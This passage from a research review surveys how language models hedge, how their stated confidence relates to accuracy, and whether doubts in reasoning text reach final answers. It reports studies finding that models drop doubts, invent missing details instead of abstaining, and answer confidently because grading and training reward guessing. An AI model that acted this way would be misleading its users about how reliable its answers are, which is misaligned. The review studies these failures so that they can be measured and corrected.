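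A model could use hedges consistently without using them as people do. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% sure, a human reader would be misled, but anyone who knew the habit could translate the word correctly. Liu and Cohan tested for habits of this kind. They define the marker internal confidence (MIC) of a phrase as the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses that phrase:

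MIC(E) = (1/S) Σ conf(s).

Here E is the phrase, S is the number of sentences that contain it, and the sum runs over those sentences. As before, conf(s) is the share of resampled replies that don't contradict sentence s, so MIC doesn't depend on whether the answers are true.

Suppose a model writes "I think" in three answers on a history quiz. Researchers draw 20 new replies to each question, and 2, 8 and 14 of them contradict the original answer. This gives confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so the MIC of "I think" is 0.6. Someone who reads every "I think" as 0.6 will be off by 0.3, 0 and 0.3, or 0.2 on average.

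Now suppose the same model uses "I think" in three answers on a geography quiz, with confidences of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85. A reader who still uses the value from the history quiz will be off by 0.3 on average. Liu and Cohan measured both kinds of error, first on new questions from the same dataset and then on questions from other datasets.

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They prompted each model to answer briefly and, when uncertain, to use at most one epistemic marker per sentence. A second language model picked out the markers, and its results agreed closely with hand labels on 300 samples. Liu and Cohan kept only markers that appeared at least ten times, and treated the absence of a marker as a marker of its own.

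Averaged over the models, the error was 0.12 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.20 on other datasets. It rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5, but only from 0.11 to 0.13 for Qwen3 32B.

A model can have a small error without choosing its words precisely. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, almost every phrase will have a value close to 1, and a dictionary with 1 for every entry will seem accurate. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors within a dataset, 0.09 and 0.08, but their phrases also differed least from one another in value.

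Liu and Cohan measured these differences with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It ranged from 0.08 for the two newer Gemini models to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the mean is 0.8, a coefficient of 0.08 puts a typical phrase only about 0.06 from the mean, so a reader would gain little from telling the phrases apart.

The models' confidence varied between answers. Liu and Cohan report that it generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task. But a few extreme cases are enough to produce that range, so some models could still have been consistent on nearly every question, with little uncertainty to express.

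They also tried a prompt telling four of the models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty. Earlier work found that such prompts make a model's wording fit its confidence better by human standards. Here, the prompt made the phrases less distinct. The coefficient of variation fell for all four models, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Whether there is a hedge matters more than which one

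Even if the confidence that each hedge stands for changes between tasks, the order of the hedges might not. A reader who knows that "probably" always means more confidence than "possibly" can at least decide which answer to check first. Liu and Cohan compared the order on each pair of datasets with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Ten of the 13 models averaged 0.69 or higher, so for most models the order seems fairly consistent across datasets.

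Much of this agreement came from sentences without a hedge. For example, suppose a model is most confident on each of two tasks when it doesn't hedge. On the first task, its hedges from most to least confident are "likely", "I think" and "possibly", and on the second the order is reversed. The rank correlation between the tasks is −1 for the three hedges alone, but rises to 0.2 when unhedged sentences are added at the top of both lists.

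Liu and Cohan therefore recalculated the correlation without the unhedged sentences. Results for five of the models show how much it changed:

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank correlation, unhedged sentences included | Rank correlation, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
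| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For four of the five models, the order of the hedges was much less stable than the full ranking suggested. Qwen3 1.7B was the clear exception. Qwen3 32B had one of the least stable orders, even though it had the smallest error on other datasets. When phrases have similar values, a small change in one value can change the order.

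Sorting hedges into two or three levels is probably safer than giving each phrase its own number. Pham Van and Tran put many phrases into a few broad groups and found that the groups fell in the expected order in two models. Liu and Cohan's plots also suggest that larger models use a few rough levels of confidence.

### A harder task changes what a phrase is worth

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) defined the confidence of a phrase as the share of answers containing it that were correct. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 are right, the phrase's confidence is 80%. They chose this definition because most readers care more about whether an answer is right than about whether the model would repeat it. They measured confidence this way for seven models, including GPT-4o and several Qwen2.5 models, on seven datasets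 of questions about law, medicine, mathematics and other subjects.

They tested the values using the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The error averaged 8.2 percentage points when a phrase's value came from the same dataset as the answers, and 17.7 when it came from a different one.

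Some of this drift would occur even if the model never changed how it used a phrase. The odds that an answer with the phrase is right are

odds with phrase = odds on the task × (share of right answers with the phrase / share of wrong answers with it).

Suppose "I think" appears in 15% of a model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones on every task, a ratio of 0.5. On an easy task where the model is right 90% of the time, the odds that an answer with "I think" is right are 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, so 82% of those answers are right. On a hard task with 40% accuracy, only 25% are. For "I think" to be right 82% of the time on the hard task too, the ratio would have to rise to almost 7. The model would have to use the phrase mainly in right answers and use a weaker one, such as "possibly", in answers it doubted more.

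The models in the 2025 study didn't use a given hedge consistently enough for the same level of confidence. The accuracy of answers containing a given phrase had an average correlation of 0.76 with the model's overall accuracy on the same dataset. MIC also correlated with task accuracy, though less strongly for most models (0.07 to 0.70).

If task difficulty were the only cause of drift, a reader could correct for it by estimating the model's accuracy from a few dozen checked answers on the new task and putting that into the formula. The order of the phrases would also stay the same, because a change in the overall odds multiplies the odds for every phrase by the same amount. But the average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.21, so the models also seem to have changed how they used the phrases.

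Chance accounts for some of the disorder. Liu and colleagues included phrases that appeared only ten times in a dataset, and if eight of ten answers with a phrase are correct, the phrase's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. However, the average rank correlation was still 0.21 when they kept only phrases with at least 100 uses. Accuracy estimates based on 100 answers are much more reliable, although they can still be too imprecise to rank phrases of nearly equal accuracy.

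A correction for the overall odds can also fail on new material of a different kind. Pham Van and Tran used one in the part of their system that scores candidate answers, to allow for how often the retrieved notes are right. The scores had a calibration error of 0.03 to 0.05 on their own benchmark. On a set of prose documents that weren't in the training data, the error for Llama was 0.35 without the correction and still 0.31 with it.

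Liu and colleagues seem too harsh when they count it as a failure that only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a phrase with an accuracy below 10%. Most of their datasets offer a choice of answers. A pure guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so even a perfect phrase for "I'm guessing" should have an accuracy of about 50%. An accuracy near zero is a reasonable goal only for open questions, such as the mathematics problems.

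In this study, more accurate models used each phrase for a more consistent level of confidence, but all seven models are now fairly old. The newer results from Liu and Cohan are mixed. Larger models usually had smaller errors, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rank correlation of 0.32, the lowest of the 13 models, even with unhedged sentences included.

### Learning a value for each phrase

A table of confidence values fitted to one model could make its hedges useful even if people misread them. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe VOCAL, a method that learns such a table from graded answers. For comparison, they first built a table from psychology studies in which people gave numbers to 115 phrases, with "impossible" at 0 and "toss-up" at 0.5.

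The human confidence values predicted errors better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where they gave an AUROC of 0.41, so its right answers tended to contain phrases that people regard as less certain. The values fitted by VOCAL raised this to about 0.6. Fitting can correct a reversed relationship between hedges and errors, as long as the reversal is consistent.

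VOCAL starts with a model's answers to questions whose correct answers are known. The prompt asks the model to reason step by step and gives it a list of phrases for expressing doubt. Each phrase has an adjustable value c between 0 and 1. For a reply with several phrases, c is their average. The method then looks for the values that make this loss as small as possible over all replies:

loss = −[z log c + (1 − z) log(1 − c)],

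where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a phrase that always appears alone, the best value is simply the share of answers with it that are right, so 7 right answers out of 10 give 0.7. This is the same quantity that Liu and colleagues measured in 2025.

VOCAL also adds a small penalty when similar phrases have different values, because rare phrases have too few answers to give a reliable value alone. The similarity depends on how many three-unit sequences the phrases share. If those units are letters, "likely" and "unlikely" have a similarity of 0.67 out of 1, so the penalty pulls the values of these opposites together. The penalty is too weak to matter much for common phrases, but it could distort the values of rare ones.

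Duan and colleagues give these values, among others, for GPT-4o on a set of science questions:

| Phrase | Fitted to GPT-4o | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| confident | 0.839 | 0.900 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

GPT-4o's fitted values seem to have been rescaled. Read literally, the last row would mean that GPT-4o was never right when it wrote "likely", which is hard to believe. All 11 fitted values that Duan and colleagues list for GPT-4o are multiples of 1/31, and they run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. Values rounded to two decimals and covering a range of 0.31 would give this pattern if someone stretched them to fill the whole scale. If so, the order remains meaningful, but the gaps between the fitted and human values are not. It is still surprising that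 "I think" ranks so far above "very likely".

Duan and colleagues compared VOCAL with other methods that need only one reply, using several combinations of model and dataset. The fitted tables gave AUROC values between 0.57 and 0.72 in these comparisons, and VOCAL did best in five of the six. It did about as well as methods that sample several replies, though some of those did better on trivia questions. These values are respectable for a method that only looks up words after the initial fitting, but they are far below the 0.95 at which automatic filtering loses few correct answers.

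A table fitted to one model also worked fairly well on others, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.72 on the science questions. But Duan and colleagues drew their training and test questions from the same six datasets, so these results don't show how a table would do on a new task. Each value in the table is close to a phrase's accuracy in the training data, so it should drift in the same way as in the 2025 study. Anyone who uses a fitted table on a new task should therefore test it on graded answers from that task. A few dozen graded answers may not be enough to fit a new table. In one test, increasing the training set from 100 to 500 answers raised AUROC from about 0.52 to 0.60.

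### By human standards

Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced the usual score for faithful calibration in 2024. It measures the gap between a model's intrinsic confidence and how decisive its wording sounds to people. A model that consistently wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% sure would score badly on those claims, even though a program with a table fitted to the model's hedges could recover its confidence without error.

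A plain average of the scores can also be high for a model that never hedges. If every claim is fully decisive, the gap is 1 minus the intrinsic confidence, so the average score equals the average confidence. A model with an average confidence of 0.9 would then score 0.9.

Liu and Cohan used the same score to find which phrases cause the mismatch. Answers with low faithfulness mostly contained phrases with a high MIC, between 0.5 and 1. When a model's confidence is close to 1 and the gap is large, the wording must sound less sure than the model is. So at least some of the mismatch comes from unnecessary hedging, which the prompt may have encouraged by telling the models how to express uncertainty.

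People don't agree on what hedges mean either. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites studies in which "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. But each person is usually fairly consistent, so a listener can learn what a friend means by a hedge. Users have much less chance to learn this about a model whose hedges stand for different levels of confidence in different tasks.

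### Are numbers any better?

Asking for a number avoids the need to interpret a phrase. Liu and colleagues also asked their seven models to state a percentage. They could then compare the calibration error of the percentages with that of the phrases, shown here in percentage points:

| Model | Phrases, values from the same dataset | Phrases, values from other datasets | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
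| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.7 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Average of all seven | 8.2 | 17.7 | 16.6 |

When their values came from the same dataset, phrases had a lower error than percentages for every model except GPT-4o. But the comparison favours the phrases, because their values were based on graded answers, while Liu and colleagues took the percentages at face value. The same graded answers could also correct the percentages. For example, if answers that a model marks as 90% certain are right 70% of the time, 90 could be replaced with 70.

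Duan and colleagues applied a standard correction of this kind, isotonic regression, to several ways of scoring GPT-4o's answers. It reduced the average calibration error of VOCAL from 0.131 to 0.028, and that of a score based on the model's word probabilities from 0.153 to 0.040. They didn't test stated percentages, but the results suggest that much of the apparent advantage of phrases in the 2025 study came from access to graded answers.

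When phrases were assigned values from other datasets, they had a higher error than percentages for six of the seven models, though for one of those six the difference was only 0.4 points. Percentages also don't need a table of values. They therefore seem slightly better for a new task without graded answers, at least with models of that generation.

A lower calibration error doesn't make percentages or verbal hedges better at finding mistakes, since even a model that gives every answer the same percentage can be well calibrated. A percentage can also look more exact than it is. People often round to multiples of 5 or 10, so "65%" may be no more precise than "probably".

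Models' use of both words and numbers to express confidence changes with the conversation. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in several imagined settings, including one where the model played an employee trying to impress a boss and another where it played a suspect answering an interrogator. In settings with a strict hierarchy, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, the models almost always expressed some level of certainty, often in both words and numbers. In a neutral setting, most used only one or neither.

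The calibration of the numbers changed sharply between settings, and across all the tests the error reached 44%. The study measured words with Yule's Y, which compares strengtheners with weakeners:

Y = (√R − 1) / (√R + 1),

where R is the odds of error with a weakener divided by the odds with a strengthener. Y is 1 if weakeners appear only on wrong answers and strengtheners only on right ones, and −1 if the reverse is true. The models' scores covered this whole range.

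Y excludes answers with neither kind of marker, so the extreme scores may be based on few answers. Pham Van and Tran's counts would give a Y of 0.46 for Qwen and 0.27 for Llama, although Llama hedged nearly three times as large a share of its wrong answers. Still, the models answered the same questions in each setting, so a harder task can't explain the changes. A table of phrase values fitted to a model in one role may therefore be wrong for the same model in another role.

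## Do doubts in the reasoning text reach the final answer?

Reasoning models write intermediate text, often thousands of words, before they give an answer. A model can express doubt in this text and then leave it out of the answer. Researchers have found many cases of this, especially on questions that lack the information needed to answer them. But models also often doubt correct work in their reasoning, and many confident false answers follow reasoning that states no doubt.

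### When is it a mistake to drop a doubt?

Suppose someone asks a reasoning model what year Amundsen reached the South Pole. The model writes in its reasoning, "One of them got there in January 1912, but I'm not sure whether it was Amundsen or Scott. I'll say 1912." Its final answer is "Amundsen reached the South Pole in 1912," which leaves out the doubt.

The reasoning could also have continued, "But Scott found Amundsen's tent at the pole, so Amundsen must have got there first, in December 1911." The model could then answer 1911 without a hedge, because it had settled the doubt. Leaving a doubt out of the answer is a mistake only if the reasoning didn't settle it.

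In an example from *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek model had to name the musician who founded the Red Hot Peppers. In its reasoning, the model chose Freddie Keppard, "but I'm not 100% sure". Its final answer then named Fred Hager, without a hedge. The paper lists Keppard as correct, but the Red Hot Peppers were Jelly Roll Morton's band, so the doubt was justified.

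The answer rarely contradicts the reasoning like this. A judge model found such mismatches in 1.0% to 1.7% of the wrong answers from two reasoning models, and in 4.3% to 4.6% of those from a third. But because the judge was looking for answers that didn't match the reasoning, it may not have counted replies that kept the same name and dropped only "I'm not 100% sure". Replies could therefore leave out doubts much more often than this.

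### Why false facts in the reasoning matter

Strong models often fail to produce facts they have stored, but they produce more of them when they reason first. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off, using 2,000 questions that mostly required a single fact. All three models did better with reasoning, and the gap was often wider when each model had up to 100 attempts at a question. Reasoning therefore brought out answers that the models almost never gave without it.

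Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning and about 28% with its real reasoning. The meaningless text gave most of the benefit on a single attempt, but real reasoning still did better over many attempts.

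The content of the reasoning helped too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement that revealed the answer and gave the model the rest of the list with reasoning turned off, and it still answered correctly. In general, lists of recalled facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

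If recalled facts can lead a model to the right answer, false ones may lead it to a wrong one. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues drew 100 reasoning texts for each question and had a model with web search check the facts in them:

| Question set | Answers right when all facts were correct | Answers right when at least one fact was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

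Hard questions could explain much of this gap, because a model that knows little about a topic will make more mistakes in its reasoning and its answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same question. For each question with at least ten reasoning texts of each kind, they plotted the share of right answers after a false fact against the share after correct facts. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. If false facts made no difference, we would expect a slope of 1.

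If the line for EntityQuestions passes close to zero, the model's accuracy on a question it gets right 70% of the time after correct facts would drop to about 60% after a false one. That drop of roughly 10 points is far smaller than the 39-point gap in the table, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in question difficulty.

Even the smaller effect is uncertain. Some of the shares may be based on as few as ten answers, and random error in the values on the horizontal axis makes a fitted line flatter. The slope could therefore fall below 1 even if false facts had no effect. The average difference between the two shares would be a better test.

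Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 27.9% to 31.3% when Gekhman and colleagues kept only reasoning texts that stated facts and got them all right. They used a web search to find those texts and did not check whether the model had hedged the facts. If models hedge false facts more often than true ones, those hedges would show which parts of the reasoning to check.

### Reasoning past missing information

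Models should express doubt when a question is missing information, and in their reasoning they often do. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 models from 2025 or earlier on 20 datasets, which include more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some are school maths problems with everything but the final question removed. One original problem gives the number of eggs that Janet's ducks lay and the price of each egg, while the shortened version asks only how much she makes at the market every day.

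To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: a DeepSeek R1 model with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they often made up the missing details and solved the resulting problem. The study tested 20 models, but the 24% average covers only these two pairs.

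When s1.1's reasoning limit was raised from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more of the complete problems but abstained no more often on the shortened school problems, and less often on another set of unanswerable ones. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The LLM judge normally received only the final answer. When it also received the reasoning, it detected more expressions of uncertainty, so some doubts in the reasoning were missing from the final answer. But it also flagged uncertainty on more questions that the models should have answered, especially for s1.1, which had learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. The study also cut off reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and forced an answer, which may have made some models answer before resolving a doubt.

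### Does thinking help newer models abstain?

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) found that thinking made one model abstain more and another less. The study tested 16 vision-language models, which accept images or video as well as text, on 1,404 pairs of tasks based on simulated physics. One task in each pair can be answered from the video. The other cannot, because a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question has no answer.

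The table shows how often six of the model versions abstained on the unanswerable tasks. The second prompt told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 49% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, not thinking | 34% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 29% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% | 66% |
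| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, less reasoning | 30% | 86% |

With the ordinary prompt, the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained 15 percentage points more often than its non-thinking version, while Qwen3-VL Thinking abstained 9 points less often than Qwen3-VL Instruct. With the second prompt, Qwen3-VL Thinking abstained more often than Instruct. It must therefore have been able to recognise many of the unanswerable tasks that it answered under the ordinary prompt. The second prompt also raised the share of answerable tasks on which it wrongly abstained, but only from 1.4% to 5.5%.

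Pramono and colleagues then took about 100 confident false answers from each of six models. For the thinking models, they recorded whether a doubt appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. A language model seems to have assigned the labels, which matched those of human annotators 93.1% of the time. The humans agreed with one another about as often, but the 93.1% figure also covers labels other than doubt.

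Across the thinking models, 17% to 24% of these answers followed reasoning with a stated doubt. Qwen3-VL Thinking had the highest rate, 24%, but that figure is based on about 100 answers. Its true rate could be between about 17% and 33%, so the ranking isn't reliable.

For this model, the reasoning contained a doubt in only roughly a quarter of the confident false answers. Across the six models, 87% to 99% of false answers were based on an invented visual detail, so the reasoning could look like an ordinary description of the video. The sample contained only false answers, so it can't show whether the models expressed doubt less often when they were right.

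### What "wait" does in a calculation

A doubt can be useful during reasoning even if it never reaches the answer. A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the text so far. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, argue that a model's internal doubt can influence later steps only once the model has put it into words. Writing "Wait, is that correct?" makes the model more likely to check its work.

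The word "only" is too strong, because a model also draws on its internal computations for earlier tokens. The "Let me think." experiment suggests that these can help even when the text contains nothing useful. But Kim and colleagues found evidence that stated doubt can help too. They cut off failed solutions to maths problems at various points, added a short expression of doubt, and let two small Qwen models continue. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. When the models restarted from 90% of the way through without the added phrase, they almost never reached it.

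The added phrase didn't show where the mistake was, so the models had to find it themselves. However, the researchers added doubts only to solutions they already knew were wrong, and the same phrase might also make a model abandon some correct ones. They also didn't test a neutral phrase of the same length, which would have shown whether the expression of doubt mattered.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained models on 800 of their own correct solutions, which the models had written under an instruction not to express doubt. After this training, one DeepSeek model solved 13 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American maths competition, down from 24. The instruction also included the words "proceed directly", so the training may have discouraged checking as well as doubt.

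Most doubts in the reasoning text would make poor warnings to a reader. Kim and colleagues looked at cases where a model questioned its work although no error had come to light. Averaged over four reasoning models, only 24.4% of these doubts were about work that was wrong. In one example, the model wrote "Wait, 2023 is 7 multiplied by 17 squared, right?", and the multiplication is correct.

The share ranged from 37.3% for the smaller of two DeepSeek models to 15.8% for Qwen3 14B. The lower share doesn't show that Qwen3 14B has worse judgment, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to doubt wrong work. Comparing the models' judgment would require knowing how often each model's work was wrong overall.

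A needless doubt during a calculation does little harm, because the model can multiply 7 by 17 squared again and continue. A doubt about a remembered fact is harder to settle. The model can recall related facts, such as Scott finding Amundsen's tent, but these come from the same memory and may also be wrong. It may also repeatedly try the same flawed reasoning before answering. Yao and colleagues found this in 5.6% to 17.9% of the wrong trivia answers from three reasoning models.

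Doubts about facts are therefore more likely to remain unresolved at the end of the reasoning, and more worth passing on to the reader. Kim and colleagues tested only maths, where 24.4% of doubts fell on errors, and the rate for remembered facts may be higher or lower.

### Stopping when doubts pile up

Kim and colleagues used a judge model to identify doubtful passages in reasoning text, and "wait" and "maybe" were the most common markers in those passages. But "wait" appears too often to be of much use as a sign of error. It appeared an average of 77 times per solution in one set of 800 solutions used to train reasoning models.

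Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, looked for more specific phrases. They compared how four models reasoned about 200 school maths problems with and without the information needed to solve them. A classifier picked out the phrases that best separated the two groups, and simple word rules reduced these to a main list of 102, including "cannot determine", "missing information" and "not specify". General phrases with "wait" and "maybe" are not on that list.

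One of their two methods uses the list to stop a model before it answers:

1. After every 250 tokens of reasoning, divide the number of listed phrases so far by the number of tokens. For example, four phrases in 500 tokens give 0.008.
2. Do this for the model's reasoning on a set of complete problems, and record the highest value for each problem.
3. Set the threshold so that only about 5% of these highest values exceed it. With 200 problems, it is the 191st value in ascending order.
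4. On a new question, stop the model as soon as its value goes above the threshold. The system can then abstain or ask the user for more information.

The chance of stopping on a complete problem is at most 5% if the new problems resemble those used to set the threshold. The other method compares the number of phrases so far with the number expected from complete problems, and gave similar results.

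Xie and colleagues tested 12 reasoning models. The table compares abstentions in their final answers, without any intervention, with how often the method above stopped the reasoning:

| Problem set | Final answers that abstained, information missing | Reasoning stopped, information missing | Reasoning stopped, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 6.8% | 70.9% | 5.4% |
| UMWP | 9.0% | 48.7% | 5.5% |
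| MiP | 1.1% | 73.4% | 3.2% |
| MMLU maths | 0.5% | 75.3% | 2.6% |

The phrases in the reasoning identified roughly half to three quarters of the flawed problems, but the models abstained on fewer than one in ten. Stopping early also cut token use on these problems by 41% to 70%.

However, the prompt may have suppressed many abstentions. It told the models to put their final answer in a box and gave an example with a letter or a number. A model may abstain less when the format asks for an answer, as in Kwon's test with forms that required a number.

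If 5% of questions were flawed and the method performed as it did on GSM-MC, about 41% of the questions it stopped on would be flawed. The method is also designed to detect missing information, not wrong answers. A model that confuses Scott's arrival with Amundsen's has been given a complete question and may never write "cannot determine".

### Reasoning text is an incomplete record

The reasoning text doesn't always show how a model arrived at its answer. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning, but gave the correct year, 2018, when it reasoned first. The reasoning text contained only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search that the model couldn't carry out. When they replaced this text with "Let me think." repeated to a similar length, the model still answered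 2018.

A model can also have internal information about its uncertainty when its reply contains no hedge. Pramono and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of three open models while they processed the videos. The probes separated answerable tasks from unanswerable ones that the models had answered confidently, with a median AUROC of 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the model. These values are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best-performing layer of each model for each test.

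## Why do a model's words and its knowledge come apart, and can training align them?

A model can have internal signs of doubt and still answer without a hedge. One likely reason is that a model tends to decline less often when a question contains a familiar name, even if it lacks the fact requested. Another is that training and benchmarks often reward a guess more than "I don't know". Newer training methods have brought a model's stated confidence much closer to how consistently it gives the same answer, but there is less evidence that they make it hedge on the answers that are incorrect.

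### A familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to study how it produces its replies. Features are patterns of internal activity that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular person. The researchers found that the model has a default circuit that makes it decline to answer. A question about something the model knows activates features that suppress this circuit, so the model can answer, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains. The same suppression can occur when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact it needs, and it may then give a confident guess instead of declining.

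IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test of this account with an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude at first declined to answer a question about him, but began to make things up when the researchers added signals of familiarity. The signals alone were enough to stop it declining, because the researchers had given it no information about Batkin.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found a similar mechanism using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many simpler directions. Some directions responded to whether the model recognised a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. By changing the activity along these directions, the researchers could make a chat model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Because they had trained the autoencoders on the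 base model, the version before chat training, they suggest that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

The directions also disrupted attention heads, parts of the network that move information between words. The affected heads normally carry facts about a name to the end of the question, where the model starts its answer. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model both less able to retrieve a fact and more likely to decline to answer.

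This mechanism could help explain why strong models rarely abstain when recall fails. Calderon and colleagues found that such models had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts tested but often couldn't produce them. The names in those questions would be familiar, so they would switch off the model's default of declining to answer, even when it couldn't recall the fact. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because in *PhantomBench* models often made up meanings for nonexistent terms, even though they could usually tell that the terms weren't real.

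Both interventions changed whether a model answered or declined, but neither shows what controls hedges, since a model that answers can still write "I think". Ji, Yu and colleagues addressed hedges more directly in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025), which treats stated uncertainty as a direction in a model's activity. Adjusting the activity along such a direction is called steering. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) point out that steering works only on models with open weights and relies on probes chosen in advance, which makes it harder to extend to new situations.

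### Guessing pays when errors cost nothing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common ways of grading models encourage them to guess, an argument that *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes up. A test that counts only right answers gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

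The earlier hypothetical model got 600 of 1,250 questions right and 400 wrong, and abstained on 250. If it had guessed on those 250 and got 50 right, its accuracy would have risen from 48% to 52%, but its wrong answers would also have risen from 400 to 600. On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, this would count as an improvement. If scoring added one point for each right answer and subtracted one for each wrong answer, the model's score would have fallen from 200 to 50.

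In general, suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses p points. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering earns an average of

c − p(1 − c).

This is above 0 only when

c > p / (1 + p).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. A penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience, raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

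Training can create the same incentive. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a reward for maths problems of 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for putting the final answer in a valid format. A wrong guess in a valid format earned 0.2, while a reply of "I don't know" without a final answer would presumably have earned nothing.

This arithmetic is a better explanation of why models fail to abstain than of why they fail to hedge. If the grader checks only the answer, "I think it was 1911" gets the same score as "It was 1911", whether or not 1911 is correct, so hedging neither helps nor hurts the model. To reward accurate hedges, the score has to depend on the confidence that the model states.

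The Brier score is best on average when a model states its actual chance of being right. It is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.40 if it states 100% confidence and 0.24, the lowest possible, if it states 60%. Several training methods now use scores of this kind as rewards, though usually the model states a number instead of a hedge.

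Developers of commercial models publish little about the rewards they use in training, so it is hard to tell how far such incentives explain those models' behaviour. The contrast between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on AA-Omniscience suggests that developers can change how often a model abstains without giving it much more knowledge, but it doesn't show which part of training caused the change.

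### Did human raters teach models not to hedge?

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chat model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, paired with reply openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with strengtheners 0.82, and openings with weakeners −1.86. None of the openings named a city, so errors can't explain the difference. But they were incomplete replies, and reward models mostly score complete ones.

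Zhou and colleagues then looked at four sets of preference data that developers had used to train the reward model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%), so the raters didn't favour firm language as such. In direct comparisons, they chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

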